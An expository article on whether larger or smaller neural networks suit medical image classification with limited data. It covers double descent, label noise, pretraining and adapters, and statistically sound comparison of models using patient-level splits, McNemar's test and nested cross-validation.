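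Tsochatzidis and colleagues called this counter-intuitive. They attributed it to depth, because each extra layer adds a non-linear step and makes it harder for training to converge. The table fits that explanation only loosely, since ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50 on both datasets. The comparison is also less clear because the learning rates differed. The researchers tested several rates for each network and chose 10⁻⁴ for ResNet-50, 10⁻⁵ for AlexNet and ResNet-101, and 10⁻⁷ for ResNet-152. ResNet-152 may not have trained far at so small a rate.

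Pretraining changed the ranking of the networks here too. On the 400 regions, it raised ResNet-50 to 0.856 and ResNet-101 to 0.859, but AlexNet only to 0.805. On the larger dataset, ResNet-50 and AlexNet both scored about 0.80.

### What is different about medical images

In most ImageNet photographs, the subject fills a good part of the frame. In medical images, the signs a doctor looks for are often tiny, such as red dots on a retina or a white patch in one part of a lung. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) measured this difference in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, using outlines drawn around the relevant region. In pet photographs, the animal covers 29.7% of the image on average. In X-rays of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the marked area covers 1.4%, or about 700 of the 50,176 pixels. Nearly everything in such an image is irrelevant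 to the label, so a network has many accidental patterns to fit.

Medical datasets also have few categories. Those listed in *Cats, not CAT scans* (van den Brandt, Fok and colleagues, 2021) have between 2 and 20, while ImageNet has 1,000. Having fewer categories lowers the interpolation threshold, which moves a given network further past the peak. But each label carries less information. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit and a choice among 1,000 categories about ten, so 5,000 diagnoses constrain a network far less than 5,000 ImageNet labels do.

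Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, trained three ResNets and three VGGs of different depths on seven radiology datasets and four datasets of ordinary images, and compared the two groups at equal sample sizes. Every task had two categories, 500 to 1,750 training images and 750 test images, and training continued until the network fitted all its labels. Error was much higher on the radiology images, even when the two datasets had similar intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers are needed to describe how the images vary.

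They explain the gap with a second property, label sharpness. With labels 0 and 1, it is

$$K=\max_{j,k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert}$$

or one divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. Radiology datasets typically had a sharpness about 2.5 times that of ordinary ones. This makes sense, since a small tumour changes the label of a breast scan and almost nothing else in it. For $N$ training images of intrinsic dimension $d$, their theory has the test loss shrinking roughly as $K N^{-1/d}$. A skin-lesion dataset they measured has a $d$ of about 12. Taken literally, the formula means that doubling the number of images would cut the loss by about 6%.

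The formula has no term for network size, so it predicts that medical tasks are harder for large and small networks alike. Higher error on scans is therefore not a reason to use a smaller network. Konz and Mazurowski caution that they can't be sure sharpness causes the gap.

### Wrong labels

Of the ways medical datasets differ from other image datasets, label noise is the most clearly relevant to network size, because heavy noise can favour a smaller network. In the chest X-ray collection that Raghu and colleagues used, software extracted the labels.

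Even curated benchmarks contain contradictory labels. Angelakis (2026), in *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification*, found that the breast ultrasound set in MedMNIST has one identical image in its training and test sets, with opposite labels. A network that has fitted its training set perfectly must get that test image wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 0.6 points on a test set of 156. Angelakis also found identical images across the training, validation and test portions of a skin-lesion benchmark. Duplicates with matching labels raise the test accuracy of a network that has memorised its training images.

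Label errors also complicate Konz and Mazurowski's account. If two identical images have different labels, the distance between them is zero and label sharpness is infinite. A high value can therefore mean either that the disease shows up as a tiny change, which a network can learn to detect, or that somebody mislabelled a scan, an error the network can only memorise.

None of the medical comparisons above varied the share of wrong labels, so they can't say whether noise made their larger networks worse.

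### Changing depth within one family

A few medical studies have compared larger and smaller versions of one design. Cedro and Chlebus came closest to a clean test. They trained four ResNets and three DenseNets from scratch, using the same settings and three random starts for each. On about 8,400 training X-rays for pneumothorax, DenseNets with 6.9, 12.5 and 18.1 million parameters had AUCs of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.87. On a COVID-19 dataset with about 3,000 training images, all seven networks scored 0.99 or 1.00, so the task was too easy to separate them.

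The table lists their pneumothorax results for ResNets alongside results from two studies that compared ResNets as part of larger diagnostic projects. *Differential diagnosis of pulmonary Talaromyces marneffei infection and pulmonary tuberculosis* distinguishes a fungal lung infection from tuberculosis on CT. *An interpretable multimodal machine learning model integrating transvaginal ultrasound and clinical features* distinguishes benign from malignant thickening of the womb lining.

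| Task | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, X-ray | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Lung infections, CT | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.754 |
| Womb lining, ultrasound | 0.805 | 0.844 | 0.840 |

ResNet-50's 0.77 on the X-rays probably reflects a training failure. Its results varied by 0.07 between random starts, against 0.01 or less for the other ResNets, and its runs ended sooner on average. ResNet-101, which has nearly twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, matched ResNet-18.

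The CT study comes closest to the classical picture of overfitting. ResNet-50 had the highest training AUC of the three networks, 0.937, but its test AUC was only 0.782. ResNet-101 had an even lower test AUC, but overfitting can't be the main reason, because its training AUC was only 0.821, below ResNet-18's 0.884. In *A multicenter-validated interpretable transformer model for pituitary microadenoma detection*, a paper on detecting small tumours in MRI scans, the deeper ResNets sometimes did best in training but much worse than ResNet-18 in validation, as the classical picture predicts.

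The ultrasound study has the opposite order, though its differences are not statistically significant. Gaps of a few points often aren't significant on small test sets. For example, *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) describes a contest on tissue images whose leading entries were statistically indistinguishable. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 also score within two points of each other in several MedMNIST results for 28-pixel images in *Deep neural networks with Fisher vector encoding for medical image classification* (2026).

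Zuniga and colleagues fine-tuned several families of networks for dementia and found that the larger version did worse in every family. They attribute this to a mild tendency to overfit that grows with capacity, but that explanation is inconsistent with VGG16 ranking first.

Very small networks can also do poorly. Angelakis trained six compact networks from scratch on 50 images per category from ten medical datasets. The smallest had about 93,000 parameters, compared with about 250,000 for each of the others, and it had the lowest average score. Its design also differs from theirs, so this is only weak evidence that the classical advice to use smaller networks on small datasets can be taken too far.

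Far fewer studies vary width. Hatoum's thesis varied the width of DenseNet-121 on chest radiographs, but the other studies from 2025 and 2026 change depth or switch architectures. None of them combines widening a single network on a few thousand scans, retuning the settings at each width, and repeating the runs with a known share of wrong labels.

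## Whether pretraining removes the penalty for size

Raghu and colleagues compared networks trained on 5,000 retinal photographs. ResNet-50 performed worst when they trained it from scratch and best when they pretrained it on ImageNet. Many hospitals start from pretrained networks, so it matters whether pretraining always cancels the disadvantage of a large network or does so only for some datasets and training methods.

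Pretraining changes what the small dataset has to do. A network trained from scratch must learn all its parameters from the hospital's scans. A pretrained network already has useful values, and the scans only determine how far they move. In linear regression we can calculate the effect. Suppose the true coefficients are $w^*$ and gradient descent starts from $w_0$ instead of zero. With more features $p$ than patients $n$, training ends at the exact fit closest to $w_0$, and for independent features of equal variance it loses on average

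$$\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)\lVert w^*-w_0\rVert^2$$

of the signal. With 100 patients, 2,000 features and a signal of 5, a start from zero loses 4.75. If pretraining brings $w_0$ within a squared distance of 0.5 of the truth, the loss is 0.475. This part of the error grows with $p$, so a good starting point makes extra size much cheaper. It does nothing about label noise, however, and the error still becomes enormous when $p$ is close to $n$.

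Deep networks gain more than this from pretraining. Dar and colleagues found that pretraining on more images could slow a network's fit to its new dataset and shrink the double descent peak, much as regularisation does.

### What each method trains

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of the pretrained network. A linear probe keeps the network fixed and trains a linear classifier on its features, with one coefficient per feature plus a constant for each category.

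Low-rank adapters (LoRA) train more parameters than a linear probe but far fewer than training the whole network would. The hospital freezes a $d\times d$ parameter matrix $W$ and replaces it with $W+BA$, where $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times d$. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which have $2dr$ parameters instead of $d^2$. For $d=768$ and $r=8$, that is 12,288 instead of 589,824.

The table gives the number of trained parameters for three sizes of vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and represents each patch with $d$ numbers. The classifier also uses $d$ features. The task has five categories. The adapters have rank 8 and are applied to two matrices in each of the network's 12 or 24 blocks.

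| Method | ViT-S, 384 features | ViT-B, 768 features | ViT-L, 1,024 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 22 million | 86 million | 303 million |
| Low-rank adapters | 147,000 | 295,000 | 786,000 |
| Linear classifier | 1,925 | 3,845 | 5,125 |

With 800 training scans and five categories, the rule of multiplying samples by categories puts the interpolation threshold at 4,000 parameters. Full fine-tuning and adapters train far more parameters than that at every model size. The linear classifier has fewer with ViT-S, about as many with ViT-B, and more with ViT-L.

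### Fine-tuned networks of different sizes

The most direct medical evidence comes from *Advancements in Medical Image Classification through Fine-Tuning Natural Domain Foundation Models*, which compares seven families of networks pretrained mostly on everyday images. Six families came in two or three sizes. The researchers searched for a suitable learning rate and trained on 80% of each dataset. The table counts the families in which the largest version had the highest test score after full fine-tuning with a linear output layer.

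| Dataset | Size | Largest version best |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 2,620 studies | 3 of 6 families |
| Retinal photographs | 3,660 images | 4 of 6 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 images | 6 of 6 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 images | 6 of 6 |

The largest versions scored highest in every comparison on the two big datasets and in about half of those on the two small ones. Scores within a family differed by at most 0.008 on any dataset, on scales that run up to 1, and the largest version never trailed the best by more than 0.006. On a few hundred test images, differences that small could easily be chance. The small datasets therefore give no reason to expect much benefit from a larger pretrained network, but they don't show a real penalty for one either.

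Comparisons between designs depend heavily on the training settings. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten pretrained networks on 12 medical datasets in *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*. At 224 pixels, DenseNet-121, one of the smallest networks, had the highest average accuracy, 87.1%. VGG16, with well over ten times as many parameters, scored 86.7%, and ViT-B/16 scored 86.1%. They concluded that convolutional networks do better than transformers when every parameter is trainable.

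Wu and Papież (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion with the same datasets in *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study*. Doerrich and colleagues had used a starting learning rate of 0.0001. Wu and Papież tried three rates for each network and found that 0.0001 usually suited convolutional networks, while transformers usually needed a rate ten times lower. On the breast ultrasound dataset, which has 546 training images, their recipe raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 83.8% to 91.7%, or about 12 more correct answers on the 156 test images. ResNet-18 scored 89.7%, which is three fewer correct answers than ViT-B/16. With a suitable learning rate, the network with 86 million parameters therefore did no worse than the one with 11 million.

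### CT networks with up to 1.2 billion parameters

Wu, Zhuang and Chen (2024), in *Large-Scale 3D Medical Image Pre-training with Geometric Context Priors*, tested a wider range of sizes. They pretrained networks of 72 million, 290 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 160,000 CT scans, then fine-tuned them on many smaller datasets. Most of the tasks were segmentation, in which the network outlines organs or tumours. Segmentation is usually scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. The table lists Dice scores in percent for the smallest and largest networks.

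| Dataset | Training scans | 72 million, scratch | 1.2 billion, scratch | 72 million, pretrained | 1.2 billion, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 24 | 82.8 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 86.2 |
| FLARE22 | under 50 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| AMOS22 | up to 300 | 87.2 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| TotalSegmentator | about 1,200 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 |

When trained from scratch, the largest network scored up to 3.4 points lower than a smaller one on the three smaller datasets. Pretraining narrowed the gap to 0.4 points on BTCV and reversed it on FLARE22, but doubled it to about two points on AMOS22, even though AMOS22 has more scans than BTCV. Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may have overfitted the 24 BTCV scans, but the FLARE22 result shows that having few scans doesn't always favour a smaller pretrained network.

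Segmentation results are also a poor guide to how many scans a classifier needs. Every point in a segmentation scan has a label, so 24 scans provide millions of labels, compared with only 24 for a classifier. The study also compared network sizes on two classification tasks. One covered 18 findings in about 50,000 chest CT scans, and AUC rose from 71.3% to 72.6% to 73.7% as the pretrained network grew. That dataset is ample, and the same networks did not improve steadily with size when trained from scratch. The other task was a yes-or-no diagnosis of COVID-19 with about 4,200 training scans. Accuracy was above 90%, and Wu and colleagues concluded that such a simple task may not need a very large network.

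### Larger frozen encoders

When a hospital freezes the pretrained network, a larger network can still help by supplying better features. This can be tested with DINOv3, a family of networks of several sizes that Meta trained on 1.7 billion images without labels. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on frozen features from three of these networks.

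| Task | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 chest X-ray findings, AUC | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.787 |
| Pneumonia on X-ray, AUC | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| 18 chest CT findings, AUC | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.791 |
| Capsule endoscopy, accuracy | 76.4% | 77.7% | 76.8% |

The gains from size are small and irregular, although each of these datasets has tens of thousands of images. Even on everyday images, the largest models gain little from extra size. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a version with almost ten times fewer parameters performs nearly as well as the largest, which has about seven billion.

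Liu and colleagues compared network sizes on only one small classification set, which has 270 training slides of lymph nodes. ViT-S detected cancer with an AUC of 0.840 and ViT-B with 0.805. The test set has only 129 slides, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04 and the difference could be chance. On the same slides, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 0.842, and two encoders pretrained on pathology images scored above 0.96. The pretraining images mattered far more here than the size of the network.

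Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, tested the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 on chest X-rays. Its frozen features did worse than a fully fine-tuned transformer and a fully fine-tuned convolutional network, each with 86 to 89 million parameters. Because the networks differed in both size and training method, this doesn't show that the larger network is worse, only that its size didn't make up for freezing it. On the smallest dataset, 7,728 training X-rays of children, the two fine-tuned networks did not differ significantly. Across the benchmark, the convolutional network did better than the transformer, both with full fine-tuning and with low-rank adapters. The two are almost the same size, so the advantage comes from something else.

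The number of features can matter more than the size of the network that produces them. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) trained carefully tuned linear classifiers on 169 frozen encoders and split their error into parts. For recent encoders, the largest part came from fitting the linear classifier to a finite training set. Encoders with more features tended to do better with plenty of labels and worse with few. With all the ImageNet labels, a ResNet-50 with four times the usual width and 8,192 features reached 76% accuracy, against 74% for a ViT-L with 1,024 features. With three labelled images per category, or 3,000 in all, the ResNet-50 reached 37% and the ViT-L 63%.

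These two encoders also differ in design and pretraining method, so the number of features can't explain the whole gap. Among the best encoders with three images per category, those with more parameters scored higher, the opposite of what a penalty for size would produce. A ViT-L with 303 million parameters scored 69.8%, a ViT-B with 86 million scored 69.3%, and a ViT-S with 22 million scored 60.4%.

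### When a larger encoder moves a task onto the peak

With a linear classifier on frozen features, test error can peak when the number of training images is close to the number of features, $p$, which the hospital fixes when it chooses an encoder. Common vision transformers produce between 384 and 1,536 features, and many medical datasets contain about that many images.

The amounts below are inferred from the regression formula, and none of the medical studies above tested them. They are the test error that label noise would add, in multiples of the noise variance, if the features were independent and the classifier used squared loss without regularisation.

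| Encoder | Features | 400 images | 800 images | 1,600 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 384 | 26 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B | 768 | 1.1 | 25 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ViT-L | 1,024 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| ViT-g | 1,536 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 24 | 0.4 |

With 800 images, replacing ViT-S with ViT-B would multiply this part of the error by about 27, and moving up to ViT-g would reverse most of that increase. With 400 images, the peak is at ViT-S instead. With 5,000 images, all four encoders have fewer features than images, and each step up in size increases this part of the error slightly. A hospital that compared only ViT-S and ViT-B on 800 scans could conclude that large networks overfit, when the error rose because the number of features in ViT-B (768) was close to the number of images.

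The real peak is likely to be lower and in a different place. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which doesn't require an exact match to the labels. With two categories, a linear classifier with $p$ coefficients can usually separate up to about $2p$ images even if they are labelled at random. Real labels are easier to separate, so with 768 features the threshold would be 1,536 images or more. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) finds that with this type of loss, too, error peaks where the training loss reaches zero.

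Features also repeat one another. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) finds a clear peak with random features but none with the features of a simple recurrent network, because those vary in only a few directions. If an encoder's 768 features vary mostly in 100 directions, the other 668 directions may vary too little to affect ordinary training.

### Experiments that bear on the inference

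The closest check uses real image features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. *Task Matrices* (2025) fits a linear map from the features of a pretrained network to those of a fine-tuned one, then measures classification accuracy with the mapped features. Accuracy generally rose with the number of images used to fit the map, but it dropped sharply when that number was near 768, the number of CLIP features, as the regression formula predicts. But the map predicts hundreds of feature values instead of a diagnosis, so a classifier trained directly on labels might show a smaller drop.

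Ordinary training can avoid the double descent peak. In Wu and Papież's benchmark, ResNet-18 has 512 features and the breast ultrasound dataset has 546 training images, so an unregularised regression on those features would be almost at the peak. Their linear classifier on the same features still reached 81.8%, close to the 82.5% of DenseNet-121, which has twice as many features. They used cross-entropy, a learning rate that shrank quickly and AdamW, an optimiser that normally includes weight decay. Any of these could have kept the classifier away from an extreme fit.

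Dar and colleagues produced a peak in test error by varying how much of a pretrained network they froze. They gave 20% of their CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and unfroze a small vision transformer one block at a time. With only the output layers trainable, the network couldn't fit its training images, and its test error was fairly low. Unfreezing the last block brought it to the interpolation threshold, where test error peaked, and unfreezing more blocks lowered the error again. With 640 training images, the final error was no higher than with only the output layers trainable, but with 4,000 it stayed higher. A hospital with noisy labels that gets worse results after unfreezing one block could therefore be near a peak, and unfreezing more might help.

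More training data can also raise a linear classifier's test error. In one set-up in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, at one model size, the smallest of three training sets gave the lowest test error and the largest gave the highest.

### What weight decay can and can't remove

Weight decay should flatten the peak for a linear classifier on frozen features, as the best ridge penalty does in linear regression. In linear regression with 800 images, 768 independent features and a signal variance five times the noise variance, the best ridge penalty lowers the added error from 25 times the noise variance to 1.7 times, according to the formula of Hastie and colleagues.

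Even the best ridge penalty doesn't remove all the error that extra features add. With the best penalty, the added error is 0.7 when the signal is spread over 384 features and 3.0 when the same signal is spread over 1,536. This calculation assumes that the larger encoder adds features without adding signal. A larger encoder that captures the disease better could easily make up the difference, which may be why the order of sizes in Liu and colleagues' tests varies from task to task. The penalty also needs tuning. In one simulation in *Features are fate* (2024), a ridge penalty raised the error of a linear model that used transferred features.

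In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero and so away from their pretrained values. An anchored penalty pulls them towards those values instead. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) predicts that both penalties, if strong, will damage what the network learned in pretraining and lead to very poor test results, and it examines them on tasks such as estimating age from face photographs with a pretrained ResNet-18. It also predicts that the choice of penalty will matter little with weaker penalties and early stopping. Weight decay on low-rank adapters pulls the network towards its pretrained state, because it shrinks $A$ and $B$ towards zero. With a linear classifier, weight decay leaves the pretrained features unchanged because they are frozen.

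## Choosing an architecture when medical data are limited

The three views lead to different choices of network size for the hospital with 1,000 scans, 800 of them for training. Under the classical view, the 11-million-parameter network is a better choice than the 43-million one. Taken literally, that view implies that something far smaller, such as a linear classifier on a few trusted measurements, would be better still. Under the double-descent account, the larger network should perform better, but only slightly. Researchers who reject parameter counting would choose the pretrained weights, the design and the regularisation first, and treat size as one more setting to tune.

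All three views support starting from pretrained weights and tuning weight decay and the learning rate, since tuning often mattered more than the choice of network on small sets of photographs. None supports using the smallest network that reaches zero training error. On the classical view, that network has fitted all the noise, and on the double-descent account, its test error is at the peak. Those who reject parameter counting would say it has too few exact fits to choose from. Defenders of the classical view would use a smaller network and the others a larger one, so the hospital should try at least two sizes.

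No general rule about network size can replace comparing candidate networks on the available data. Arruda, Lima and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of CNN Capacity Applied to Left Ventricle Segmentation*, trained 1,620 networks from scratch to outline part of the heart on MRI, using up to 10,000 images from 100 patients. The larger of two EfficientNets did better at every dataset size. Among ResNets, the 50-layer network did worse than the 18-layer one until there were about 4,000 images. With fewer images than that, the larger network was therefore better in one family and worse in the other.

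### Ten errors against thirteen

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) compared six networks as the main part of their classifier in *Fusing hand-crafted and deep-learning features in a convolutional neural network model*. They had 1,100 microscope images of prostate tissue, about half showing cancer, which they split 3:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. The parameter counts include the layers they added, and the intervals in the last column come from the formula below.

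| Network | Parameters (millions) | Errors on 220 test images | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 14.7 | 10 | 95.5% | 91.8–97.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.5 | 13 | 94.1% | 90.2–96.5% |
| VGG-11 | 12.7 | 14 | 93.6% | 89.6–96.2% |
| VGG-16 | 18.2 | 14 | 93.6% | 89.6–96.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.6 | 25 | 88.6% | 83.8–92.2% |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.6 | 31 | 85.9% | 80.7–89.9% |

Huang and colleagues recommended ResNet-18 and concluded that accuracy tends to fall as parameters are added within a family. However, the two VGGs tied, and the network with the fewest parameters had the second-lowest accuracy.

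The intervals are Wilson intervals. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $N$ independent images, with $z = 1.96$, the ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

ResNet-18's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 92% and 97.5%, a range that contains the scores of ResNet-50 and both VGGs. Larger test sets narrow the range slowly. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, simulated test sets from the outputs of 19 models on 12 medical classification tasks. A typical 95% interval was 10 percentage points wide with about 250 images, and halving that width for balanced accuracy took about 1,000 images. They also found the Wilson interval the most reliable for accuracy on very small test sets, though its advantage over resampling methods mattered only below about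 25 images.

### Comparing networks on the same images

Both networks classified the same 220 images, so McNemar's test is a better way for the hospital to compare them than two separate intervals. The test uses only the images that exactly one network got right, because the others don't show which network is more accurate. If the networks are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one that got a given one of these images right.

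The published error counts limit the possible results of this test for the two ResNets. ResNet-18 missed 3 cancers and raised 7 false alarms, while ResNet-50 missed 9 and raised 4. They can share at most seven errors (3 missed cancers and 4 false alarms). In that case, ResNet-18 alone was wrong on 3 images and ResNet-50 alone on 6, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 51% of the time. If they share no errors, the split is 10 to 13 and the probability is 68%. Either way, the test gives no reason to prefer ResNet-18.

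Models may differ more in the kinds of errors they make than in the total number. ResNet-50 missed nine cancers and the other model missed three, a difference a clinician would notice. But ResNet-50 had a slightly higher AUC (0.986 against 0.983), so lowering its cut-off might catch many of the cancers it missed, while causing more false alarms.

Testing two networks on the same scans helps most when they fail on many of the same ones. Suppose two networks each make 20 errors on the hospital's 200 test scans and 10 of those errors are on the same scans. The difference between their error rates has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.0 if each network were tested on its own 200 scans. A real advantage of one or two points would still usually go undetected.

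### Why the best of many looks too good

Both ResNets got all 220 validation images right, so the validation set could not show which was better, and Huang and colleagues based their recommendation largely on test accuracy. A network with a true accuracy of 95.5% would get all 220 right less than once in 25,000 tries, so the validation images were probably not a comparable sample. Choosing a network by its test accuracy makes it look more accurate than it is. If six networks had a true accuracy of 94% and made independent errors, the best would score about 96% on 220 images, and the best of 20 would score about 97%. The effect is smaller when the networks share errors.

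Cross-validation reduces the noise but does not remove this bias. In five-fold cross-validation, the hospital divides its scans into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until it has tested on every scan. With all 1,000 scans used for testing, and the same error rates and overlap as before, the standard error of the difference between two networks would be about 1.0 point instead of 2.2. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the five training sets share scans. In *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, a 2026 study on medical images, cross-validation predicted later test performance better than a single validation set in all 24 comparisons, with the largest gains on the smallest samples.

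If the hospital also uses the five folds to pick the learning rate or the network, the best score is again partly luck. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends nested cross-validation, which puts the choosing inside a second loop. For the hospital it would work as follows:

1. Hold out one fifth of the scans (200) and leave them alone.
2. Split the other 800 into four parts. Use them to choose the best settings for each network size, training on 600 scans and validating on 200 each time.
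3. Retrain each size with its chosen settings on all 800, and test both on the 200 held-out scans.
4. Repeat with each of the other fifths as the held-out part.

Nested cross-validation with two network sizes and 20 settings each takes 800 tuning runs, plus 30 final runs if the hospital uses three random seeds. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports Varma and Simon's finding that the resulting performance estimate is almost unbiased. The estimate applies to the whole selection procedure rather than to one particular network, and the hospital still has to rerun the selection on all its scans to get the network it will use.

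Cross-validating only one network cannot show whether a smaller or larger network is better. Huang and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation on ResNet-18, whose accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 96.8% across the folds. They did not do the same for ResNet-50, which scored 1.4 points lower on the test set.

### Patients and random seeds

All of these calculations assume independent images, but scans from one patient are not independent. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, measured the effect on test accuracy for optical coherence tomography, which uses light to produce stacks of nearly identical slices. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times, splitting images either at random or by patient or scan volume. On one retinal dataset, the same network scored 90% with the random split and 60% with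 the proper split by patient or volume.

Splitting by patient can also reveal how little independent test data there is. Jiang, Situ and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence model*, predicted abnormal blood lipids from 1,757 liver images of 89 patients. They chose ResNet-18 partly because it was the shallowest ResNet. On three of four tasks, its accuracy fell from 97–99.9% in cross-validation to 83–94% on unseen patients. For triglycerides they report 0.853 ± 0.025, where 0.025 is the standard error for 197 independent images. At about 20 images per patient, those images come from about ten people, and all images from one person carry the same blood result, so they are not independent.

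Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, made one of the more careful comparisons of network size, using 1,867 test images of blood cells from 28 unseen patients. Resampling patients instead of images gave the smaller network, EfficientNet-B0, an AUC from 0.77 to 0.93. B0 led the larger EfficientNet-B1 by only 0.010 in one training run, which was not significant, but by 0.044 (0.882 versus 0.838) when averaged over three random seeds. A hospital that trained each network once could have seen either gap. Even the larger gap is only suggestive, because B1's scores varied by 0.028 from seed to seed and both networks used the same fixed learning rate and weight decay.

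### How often claimed gains survive

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical image computing. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers included a significance test. The median lead over the runner-up was one percentage point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. For 43 classification papers that reported enough detail, they calculated the probability that the runner-up was in fact at least as good as the winner. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the papers and 30% in 58%. They estimate that supporting a one-point lead requires a test set at least eight times larger than the median.

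Christodoulou and colleagues' method probably overstates the problem for accurate networks. The papers did not report how often two networks were right on the same image, so they assumed 67%, the median from other datasets. Two networks with accuracies of 91% and 90% must both be right on at least 81% of images, so in such cases the calculation used that minimum, which implies that the networks never misclassify the same image. With 500 images, this gives a 30% probability that the runner-up is as good. If the networks shared 40 errors, the probability would be about 10%, still twice the usual limit. The calculation also leaves out random seeds and uneven tuning, which would raise the figures.

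Rerunning experiments gives more direct evidence, though there is less of it. In *MalariaNet*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) reran their own experiments on 27,558 blood cells from about 200 slides, using three seeds and keeping all cells from the same slide in the same split. Four design features had each appeared to add between 0.4 and 0.8 points under the usual random split. In the rerun, all four gains shrank to within the noise between seeds, and two became losses.

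### A short procedure

1. *Fix the rules first.* Split by patient, and write down which networks, settings and measure the comparison will use, along with the smallest gap that would matter to doctors. The evidence for splitting by patient is strong. The smallest gap that matters is a clinical judgement.

2. *Estimate where the interpolation threshold lies.* Multiply images by categories and compare the result with the number of parameters that training will adjust. Theory supports this estimate well for a linear classifier on frozen features, the one case where a hospital is likely to land near the threshold and should tune a ridge penalty. For a fully trained network it is only a rough guide.

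3. *Look at the training error.* A network that only just reaches zero may be near the peak, and one that stays well above zero after long training may be too small or too strongly regularised. This follows from the experiments on effective model complexity, although nobody has tested it as a diagnostic rule on small medical datasets.

4. *Vary size and regularisation together.* Pretrained networks come in fixed sizes, so this usually means two or three backbones from one family, not a range of widths. Give each the same number of trials over learning rate and weight decay. The evidence for tuning the learning rate is strong. On weight decay it is mixed: Arruda and colleagues found no significant effect (p = 0.70), but they tested only for a steady rise or fall across three values and would have missed a best value in the middle. The number of trials is a matter of judgement and budget.

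5. *Compare on the same patients.* Use nested cross-validation and at least three seeds, and resample patients to get an interval for the difference between the two sizes. Statistical theory supports all of this except the number three, which is a convention.

6. *Check calibration.* Fit a temperature on validation scans, never on the test set. In the blood-cell study, this halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy for EfficientNet-B1, from 0.082 to 0.041, but did nothing for a small vision transformer.

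7. *Test at another hospital.* On slides of the same parasite from another laboratory, the sensitivity of the malaria network fell from 94% to 74%. Few researchers take this step. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of 16 publications on dental X-rays, found external validation in only two studies. Small internal gaps between network sizes may well disappear, or reverse, next to a drop of this kind.

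### When the sizes tie

With 1,000 scans, the interval for the difference will most likely include zero. The hospital can then choose on other grounds, several of which favour the smaller network.

Cost and speed are the clearest reasons to choose a small network. One malaria network has about 21,000 parameters and scored about one point below larger networks such as MobileNetV2. It takes under a second per cell on a microcontroller from a family priced below ten dollars, so a clinic without an internet connection could use it. The difference in cost and speed between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 matters far less to a hospital with a server in its radiology department.

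A small network is also easier to check, mainly because retraining it takes less computation. With the same computing resources, researchers can run more seeds, more repeats of cross-validation and more tests with altered scans. People still can't inspect 11 million parameters any better than 43 million, whereas a doctor can look at each coefficient of a linear classifier that uses a few measurements.

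Networks that score equally well on clean test images may still differ in robustness. When Hou and colleagues degraded the images to imitate a poor microscope, their small network was the second most robust of eight, behind ResNet-18, which is 530 times larger. A hospital that expects worse images from other scanners should therefore include some in the comparison before choosing the smaller network.
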